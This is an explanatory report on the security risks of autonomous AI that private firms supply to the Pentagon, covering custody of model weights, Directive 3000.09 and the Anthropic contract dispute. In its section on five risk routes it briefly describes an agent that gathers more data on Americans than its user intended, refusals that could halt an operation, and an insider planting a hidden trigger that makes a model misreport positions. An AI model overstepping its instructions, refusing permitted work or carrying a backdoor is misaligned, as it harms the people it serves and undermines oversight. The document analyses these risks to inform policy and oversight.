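# National security risks from autonomous AI systems run by private companies under government contract

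## How the government uses private autonomous AI, and how it becomes a security risk

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some of these systems are only software. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can do little on its own except answer. With tools such as a web browser, a terminal or access to other software, it becomes an agent that can search a database, write a script, run it, read the error message and try again. Other systems steer a machine, such as a drone, a boat or a ground vehicle. The United States government buys both kinds, largely from private companies. The most relevant buyer here is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

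The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can fire without further input is still autonomous even if an operator can override it. Because the classification depends only on who selects the target, a ship's defensive gun that follows fixed rules may count as autonomous even if it uses no machine learning. A language model that plans a week of supply flights unsupervised falls outside the definition because it is not a weapon. Usage is looser outside the Pentagon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous," "operator-supervised"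 and the newer "agentic warfare."

### Who holds the weights, the servers and the switch

Much of the security argument is about custody. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, consist of model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A different party may control each of five things: the weights, the servers for inference (running the model), the release of new versions, the logs of what users asked and what the system did, and the ability to cut off access.

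In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model's weights on machines it owns or rents, and government employees use the model over a network, much as private customers would. The developer can swap in a new version, block a request or close the account. Restrictions meant for the general public also apply to officials. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the model refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record indicated that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

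A copy on a classified network works differently, and the same order describes one in unusual detail for a public document. The order comes from the lawsuit over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, a dispute about limits on use in which federal courts have reached different results. Anthropic supplied the technical evidence, and the government did not rebut it. The company delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further role in deployment. It cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the prompts. The copy does not change on its own, so changing it requires Anthropic to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it is approved for operations. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor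 cannot intervene.

Those facts describe one supplier. Other companies may have agreed to deliver their models on other terms.

A contractor-built drone or vessel carries its software on board. Its radio link can fail, or an enemy can jam it, so the onboard computer has to work for a while without contact with the operator or the contractor. The armed forces hold the vehicle, but the contractor often keeps the source code and training data and employs the engineers who understand them. The contract determines how much of the software the government may read or change.

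| | Developer hosts the model | Copy on a classified network | Contractor-built drone or vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Government or its contractor has a copy; developer keeps the original | On board; contractor usually keeps the original |
| Servers | Developer or its cloud provider | Government or approved cloud provider | The vehicle's own computer |
| Updates | Developer, at will | Developer trains a new model; government tests and installs it | Contractor writes them; government tests them |
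| Logs | Developer, subject to contract | Government side | On the vehicle, then wherever the contract sends them |
| Power to cut access | Developer and government | Government side; developer can only decline to supply the next model | Operator; contractor can only withdraw support, parts or licenses |

Intuitions from consumer software are most misleading for the classified copy of an AI system, because the supplier can neither shut it off nor see what it is doing. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was a purely contractual limit. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

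### How much the government buys

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic was one of four frontier AI developers to win Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth as much as $200 million. The contracts covered language models, agentic workflows and cloud infrastructure. Their value is a poor guide to how much the military relies on these models. The figures are ceilings, and even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million, that would equal less than 0.1% of the $961.6 billion that defense leaders sought for 2026 (WinBuzzer, *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*, 2026).

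The number of people and networks that AI tools reach is a better measure of the military's use of AI. Soon after the 2025 awards, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the first announcement named seven companies and that the Pentagon added Oracle within hours. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because it now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Some of the eight companies train frontier models, while others are better known for chips or rented computing, so the military has fewer separate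 frontier models to choose from than the number of suppliers suggests.

The networks are labeled Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 stores and processes information classified up to secret, and Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The Pentagon describes the AI's purposes broadly, as combining data, improving situational awareness and supporting decisions in complex operations. WinBuzzer reported that officials did not disclose contract values, start dates or which models would run first.

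Contracts for machines can be much larger than contracts for AI models. By the start of October 2026, Boeing had won $552 million for a new uncrewed refueling aircraft, according to a headline that ran alongside Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). That award is more than two and a half times the ceiling of any of the 2025 model contracts.

More such awards are likely. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide robotic systems across the armed forces. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, connects the plan to the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027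 as the date for initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorization, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, though special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Army has also ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028.

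### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The January 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through it, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it set no major new limits.

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it leaves "appropriate" undefined. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Its more concrete requirements concern design and testing. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. It must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. It must also have an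 interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The weapon must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman. By then the weapon must have a legal review, a monitoring regime, and a demonstrated ability to take new programming fast enough to correct bad behavior. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, environments or targets, it must go through both reviews again. This affects contractors because a large enough software update can mean that an approved weapon needs new approval.

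Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemption also covers supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming objects, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any other weapon if there is an urgent military need.

The directive's omissions matter more for privately built AI. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or anything else that is not a weapon system. This excludes an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks, an uncrewed tanker that carries no weapons, and a language model that sorts intelligence and suggests targets to a human officer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target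 to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive also binds Pentagon offices rather than companies. It affects contractors through the terms of their contracts and the tests their products have to pass.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version, though an unpublished revision is possible. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if a rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions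 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so outsiders will have trouble checking how either version works in practice.

Rules for systems outside the directive are less thorough and more scattered. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but it has less force than a formal instruction. Guidance on software development that took effect on September 8, 2026, goes further. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a person must approve AI changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and approved AI services must let designated officials audit their use.

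### Five routes from contract to security problem

A private system can become a national security concern in five ways: the supplier withholds or alters it, it acts outside its instructions, someone steals or sabotages it, the government comes to depend on it even though it is unreliable, or the people who control it misuse it. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one can create another.

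Google set a clear precedent for withholding AI from the government. It was the main industry partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 program to find targets and other battlefield intelligence with AI, but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The data analytics company Palantir took over the contract. Alteration is harder to illustrate. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its model or change its behavior in the middle of operations. His assessment relied on a claim of backdoor access, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government had backed away from that claim by August. The concern fits a developer-hosted model much better, because the developer can change the system overnight. Trump's June memorandum aims to prevent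 such interference everywhere. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Such contract clauses do not give the government later models from a company that has decided to stop selling to it.

A system can also go beyond its instructions when neither the company nor the agency wants it to. Language models sometimes produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and both sides in the Anthropic case accepted that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, which concerned surveillance, an analyst asks an agent to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and the agent follows every lead it finds and ends up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the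 user intended." The equivalent for a weapon is what the directive calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that no commander meant to target. Government custody of the model does little to help, because a static copy on a government server can misread an order as easily as a hosted one, and the supplier's engineers, who may know the model's failure modes best, are not monitoring it.

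A model's weights are files, so an employee could copy them onto a drive and sell them to a foreign service. The buyer could then run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards through further training, and search for inputs that make the Pentagon's copy fail. Malicious distillation is a slower method, in which an outsider trains a rival model on the original's answers. The June memorandum singles it out and orders the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to help willing companies defend themselves. More capable models are more valuable to steal. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported in June that Michael was concerned about what he called "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company itself offers for defensive security work.

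An insider at the supplier could sabotage a model without stealing anything. They could train in a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model misreport a ship's position, and the fault would still be there when the weights were copied onto the classified network. Pentagon testers send models realistic prompts and check the responses, but they may well miss a trigger phrase that no tester thinks to type.

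The White House and its critics partly agree on the fourth concern, dependence. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors." In an opinion essay, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace the problem to decades of outsourcing under presidents of both parties. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces, and it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Toh and Mullins also cite press reports that the Pentagon has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems after ordering it out. Their claim that the military is "by and large renting" its AI is compatible with the court's account of a copy that the supplier cannot touch, because the military can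 have full control over whether a model runs and still be unable to repair it, retrain it or quickly replace it.

Dependence becomes dangerous when the system is unreliable, and the evidence on reliability is patchy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report of October 14, 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said that project requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and a team that has identified risks may just be doing its job. The uncertainty about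 monitoring is more troubling, because a unit can rely on a system for months without noticing that it is failing.

An autonomous system can also become a security risk through misuse, when it works exactly as its user wants. An official could tell an agent to assemble files on people who attended a lawful protest, using purchased location data and public posts. That once took many analysts, any of whom might have objected or talked to a reporter, but an agent could do much of it for one person in an afternoon. The June memorandum forbids unauthorized or unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's civil liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing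 Guardrails on AI* (2026). In a July 2026 letter about the classified-network agreements, Senator Warren's office raised the danger of misuse and the Pentagon's failure to tell Congress or the public how it uses the tools. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The supplier cannot see prompts on a classified network, so only the government has the record of what an official asked for.

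## Who should set the limits on use: the government or the supplier

Anthropic cannot see how officials use the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it had to rule out unwanted uses in the contract beforehand. The company and the Pentagon spent the winter of 2025–26 arguing over two such restrictions. Their dispute is unusually well documented because much of the correspondence is in a court record.

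### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies it as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of contract outside the government's main procurement rulebook. Separately, Claude reached classified networks inside Palantir's software.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause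 covering the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft language with Under Secretary Emil Michael. On January 15 Amodei sent a detailed proposal and wrote that he based it on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not on any wish to second-guess the military. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

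In early January, American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a threat to their access. *Pentagon gives AI firm ultimatum* (Phillips, 2026) relays the Pentagon's account that the way Anthropic asked suggested that it might disapprove. The court record does not show whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the talks collapsed, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

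On January 9, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's demand to every contract for AI services. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, from the Department of War (2026), gave the acquisition under secretary 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to those contracts. It also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." An exception for Anthropic would then have gone against department policy. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not fully share its makers' aims.

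Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private production, to compel it to comply.

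Amodei publicly refused on February 26. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he wrote that the company still wanted to serve the Pentagon with the two limits in place. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either use. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic "just couldn't get there" and accused it of leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike Trump. Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour after Trump's post.

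### The case for government control

Michael's main argument was that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy without a mandate. "That is not democratic," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He still wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications," and his example was a drone swarm that attacks a base faster than people can react. A limit on *lethal* autonomous warfare might not stop a system from shooting down uncrewed drones, but a commander would want that settled before an attack.

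Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Thayer is an attorney at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government. He grants that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." In its brief, the institute adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

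Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its own contractors. So both sides agree that either may refuse to do business with the other. They disagree over whether a company may attach conditions to a sale.

Michael's practical worry came from reading older contracts. In a speech that Stone described in a March 3, 2026 Reuters report, Michael said that agreements signed under the Biden administration contained dozens of restrictions. They covered the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, and they kept users from planning an operation that might lead to explosions. If an operator broke the terms, Michael said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation." He did not name the supplier, though Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified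 systems when he reviewed the contracts.

Stone's report quotes no contract text, so the details depend on Michael's account. They also seem to conflict with the policy the court described, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations. Both accounts could be true, since the older contracts may have carried over terms written for civilians. Agencies began using Claude in 2024, before the Pentagon got the national security version in March 2025, and Anthropic's general policy, as Breaking Defense quotes it, forbids using Claude to design weapons or to track people for battlefield management.

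A model could stop in mid-operation because its supplier cut it off or because it refused a prompt. The court found that Anthropic has no means of cutting off a deployed copy, but refusals come from training, so a static copy on a government server can still refuse. Ma reports that Michael also raised this risk, telling a podcast he feared "some refusal" might leave troops at risk in the next operation. The court's findings do not rule this out, though the Pentagon's own tests before deployment should catch the more common refusals. An "all lawful uses" clause does little to prevent the rest, because it does not change how the model was trained.

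Michael also said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If they did, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because it would not want to have to call a supplier during a missile attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Offering exceptions, even clumsily, would have loosened that policy.

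The veto argument also depends on the number of other suppliers. While Claude was the only such model on the classified networks, one company's refusal left the Pentagon with nothing comparable to use there. Michael's remedy was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google on identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy." By May 2026 eight companies had agreements for those networks, so any one supplier's conditions mattered less than in January.

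### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022

Outside AI, the most relevant precedent is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukrainian forces used after Russia's invasion in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. The Reuters story, carried by Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service* (2025), cites three people familiar with the command, who said Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut near Beryslav, and RBC-Ukraine adds that employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. All three outlets repeat the same Reuters investigation,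 so they do not independently confirm its account of the shutdown, which rests on unnamed sources.

The evidence about a separate episode, over Crimea, is much firmer. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet with drones. Musk replied that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything," according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that coverage had never reached that far and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Fortune (2023) reports a further correction, that Musk's policy against using Starlink for an attack on Crimea predated the night of the attack. Musk's reason for refusing was that SpaceX would otherwise be "explicitly complicit in a major act of war." Snopes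 (2023), a fact-checking site, treats his posts as in effect an admission that he made the decision.

The Crimea refusal alone is enough to support the Pentagon's general point. Musk, an unelected businessman, decided how far a country at war could carry an attack because his company ran the network. The comparison with Claude is weaker because the Pentagon's copy of Claude runs without Anthropic, whereas Starlink works only while SpaceX keeps it running. Musk also ruled on a specific attack, while Anthropic set its limits in writing beforehand and, by Amodei's account, never objected to a particular operation. Among current AI agreements with at least partly public terms, OpenAI's is the closest to Starlink, since OpenAI runs the filters on a cloud service and can update them.

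### The case for supplier limits

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. His objection to the weapons use was mostly about engineering. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but said today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

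This argument has some merit, because the company that trained a model has seen it fail in ways that a customer may not discover for months. But the Pentagon knows what a mission demands and how often human crews make mistakes, and its directive already requires realistic testing before it fields an autonomous weapon. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate for Claude in a targeting task, so an outsider cannot judge how far the model falls short of the reliability needed. A limit based on reliability should also lapse as models improve. Amodei's wording allows for that, but he also wanted "proper guardrails" around such weapons, which better models do not provide.

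On surveillance, by contrast, Amodei's main complaint is about the law, which lets agencies buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do it for everyone. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that officials have long been free to analyze data they buy, and that the cost of reading it all was the main restraint. A language model removes that restraint and could give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The post treats some cell phone location data as an exception because of a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, so Amodei's reference to "movements" may be a little too broad. A comment from the University of Oxford also finds significant gaps in the law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance.

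Michael replied that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that went through the democratic process. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as surveillance. OpenAI says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press infers the opposite from Hegseth's insistence on allowing any lawful purpose. It argues that the government must think some mass surveillance is legal, or it would have lost nothing by agreeing to Anthropic's ban. That doesn't quite follow, because a department may resist a redundant ban to keep a supplier from deciding what counts as a breach. Still, if an agency buys location records in bulk and calls the result analysis, "surveillance" in the contract may cover less than most readers assume.

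Critics of supplier limits can accept that the law has gaps and still question why Anthropic should fill them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that Congress should restrict military uses of AI that the public finds unacceptable and strengthen the legal protections around procurement if people dislike the government coercing a company. Anthropic's best answer is that a refusal to sell, unlike a law, restricts only one product, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out on February 24. Whether a supplier can restrict use under a particular deal is an ordinary procurement question. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) says it depends on the acquisition pathway, the type of contract and the terms the parties negotiate.

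An essay in Lawfare reverses the politics of the dispute by asking whether a future president should be able to drop xAI as a supplier if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Most people who supported Anthropic would presumably say yes. The example supports a government's right to change suppliers, which Anthropic never contested. It also shows that supplier limits can favor either political side, and that anyone who relies on them depends on the views of whoever runs the company at the time.

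The court found that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce the two limits by technical means. "Veto power" therefore does not describe them well, and they were a poor safeguard for the public. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or an official who chose to tell it. Employees may be a stronger check than the contract. Hundreds of workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization.

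### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its deal hours after Hegseth announced the Anthropic designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses and a March 2 amendment, but not the full contract. Google reached its agreement in late April, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source. The details of Google's agreement come mostly from a report by the news site The Information, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full terms are classified.

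| | Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Court record, company statement | Excerpts the company published | Press reports, company statement |
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
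| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of them where law or policy requires a human | Same wording as for surveillance |
| Filters on the model | Anthropic cannot intervene once the Pentagon has its copy | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |

OpenAI says that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The contract language alone does not support this claim. OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the clause forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it mostly repeats limits the Pentagon already places on itself. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot.

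The technical controls are more substantial. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens. In a longer paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of the system may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's clauses would have. That would be odd, since the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits for fear of giving a supplier a veto.

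There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the filters. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that OpenAI still planned to build some of them. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need software on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link. But a connected drone could take its targets from a model in a distant data center, and it would still be autonomous under the directive's definition if no operator chose the targets.

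Tillipman also asks which term prevails if a filter blocks something that the law allows. OpenAI's published excerpts do not settle this. Hegseth's January memorandum demanded models free from usage constraints, which suggests that the Pentagon would put lawful use ahead of the filter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to know that the arrangement is fragile. Tillipman quotes him telling employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions." Altman hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to promise the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

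Google appears to have conceded more. The company has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Its guardrail also uses the word "appropriate," which the Pentagon leaves undefined in its own directive. As reported, the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the guardrail would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

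Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms of Google's Pentagon AI deal "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," Axios reports. More than 600 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google says that providing access to its commercial models under standard industry terms is a responsible way to support national security. In a statement printed by 9to5Google, the company says it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

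The same approach may spread beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's discretionary policies.

### What a clause tied to current law protects

OpenAI says that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so that later, looser rules would not loosen the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not achieve this. Courts ordinarily read "lawful" as lawful at the time someone acts. To keep the older law in force between them, parties have to include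 a freezing clause, which expressly fixes the rules as of the signing date. The published excerpts of OpenAI's contract contain no such clause.

Howard and Versweyveld's main precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. Savings institutions had agreed with federal regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes," and Congress later abolished an accounting treatment that the regulators had promised them. Howard and Versweyveld read the Court as holding that the phrase covered later laws too, so the new statute applied and the only question left was whether the government owed damages for the change.

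Some of their other cases fit less well. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the lifetime passes that a railroad had given them in a settlement, because Congress had since banned free passes. The case shows that a stricter law overrides an older contract, but OpenAI's critics fear a looser one. Whether the old limits would still apply then depends on the contract's wording, which favors the critics. OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but that sentence only describes what that version requires and does not commit the Pentagon to keep following it.

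Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the government, which cannot sign away its power to legislate. A simpler clause, of the kind Anthropic used for its two limits, would avoid much of that difficulty. The Pentagon could promise not to use a product in a certain way whatever the law allows, and Congress could still pass any law it liked.

How much protection OpenAI's clause provides depends on what changes. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data without a warrant, the ban would apply to the Pentagon with or without the contract, and "lawful purposes" would no longer include such purchases.

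The Pentagon could rewrite Directive 3000.09 to require less testing without going through Congress, and Trump's June memorandum has already ordered an update. On the ordinary reading of the contract, OpenAI's limit on weapons would weaken on the day such a change took effect. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, said in March that, apart from the law, the contract holds the Pentagon only to its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants. The surveillance terms are harder to weaken because they rest largely on the Fourth Amendment and on statutes. A correction to the Astral Codex Ten post also notes that the Pentagon can change its policies at will but cannot change laws.

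Government lawyers can also reinterpret an unchanged law, and even a perfect freezing clause would not protect against that. After the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel claimed that the president had inherent power to authorize bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Officials could call the program lawful until Congress eventually ended it.

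OpenAI's March amendment offers some defense against this because it bans a specific practice instead of relying only on the law. It rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Tillipman sees two ways around the ban. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could make it depend on the government's own reading of those laws, and the word "intentionally" could exempt an agent that gathers information on Americans while doing something else.

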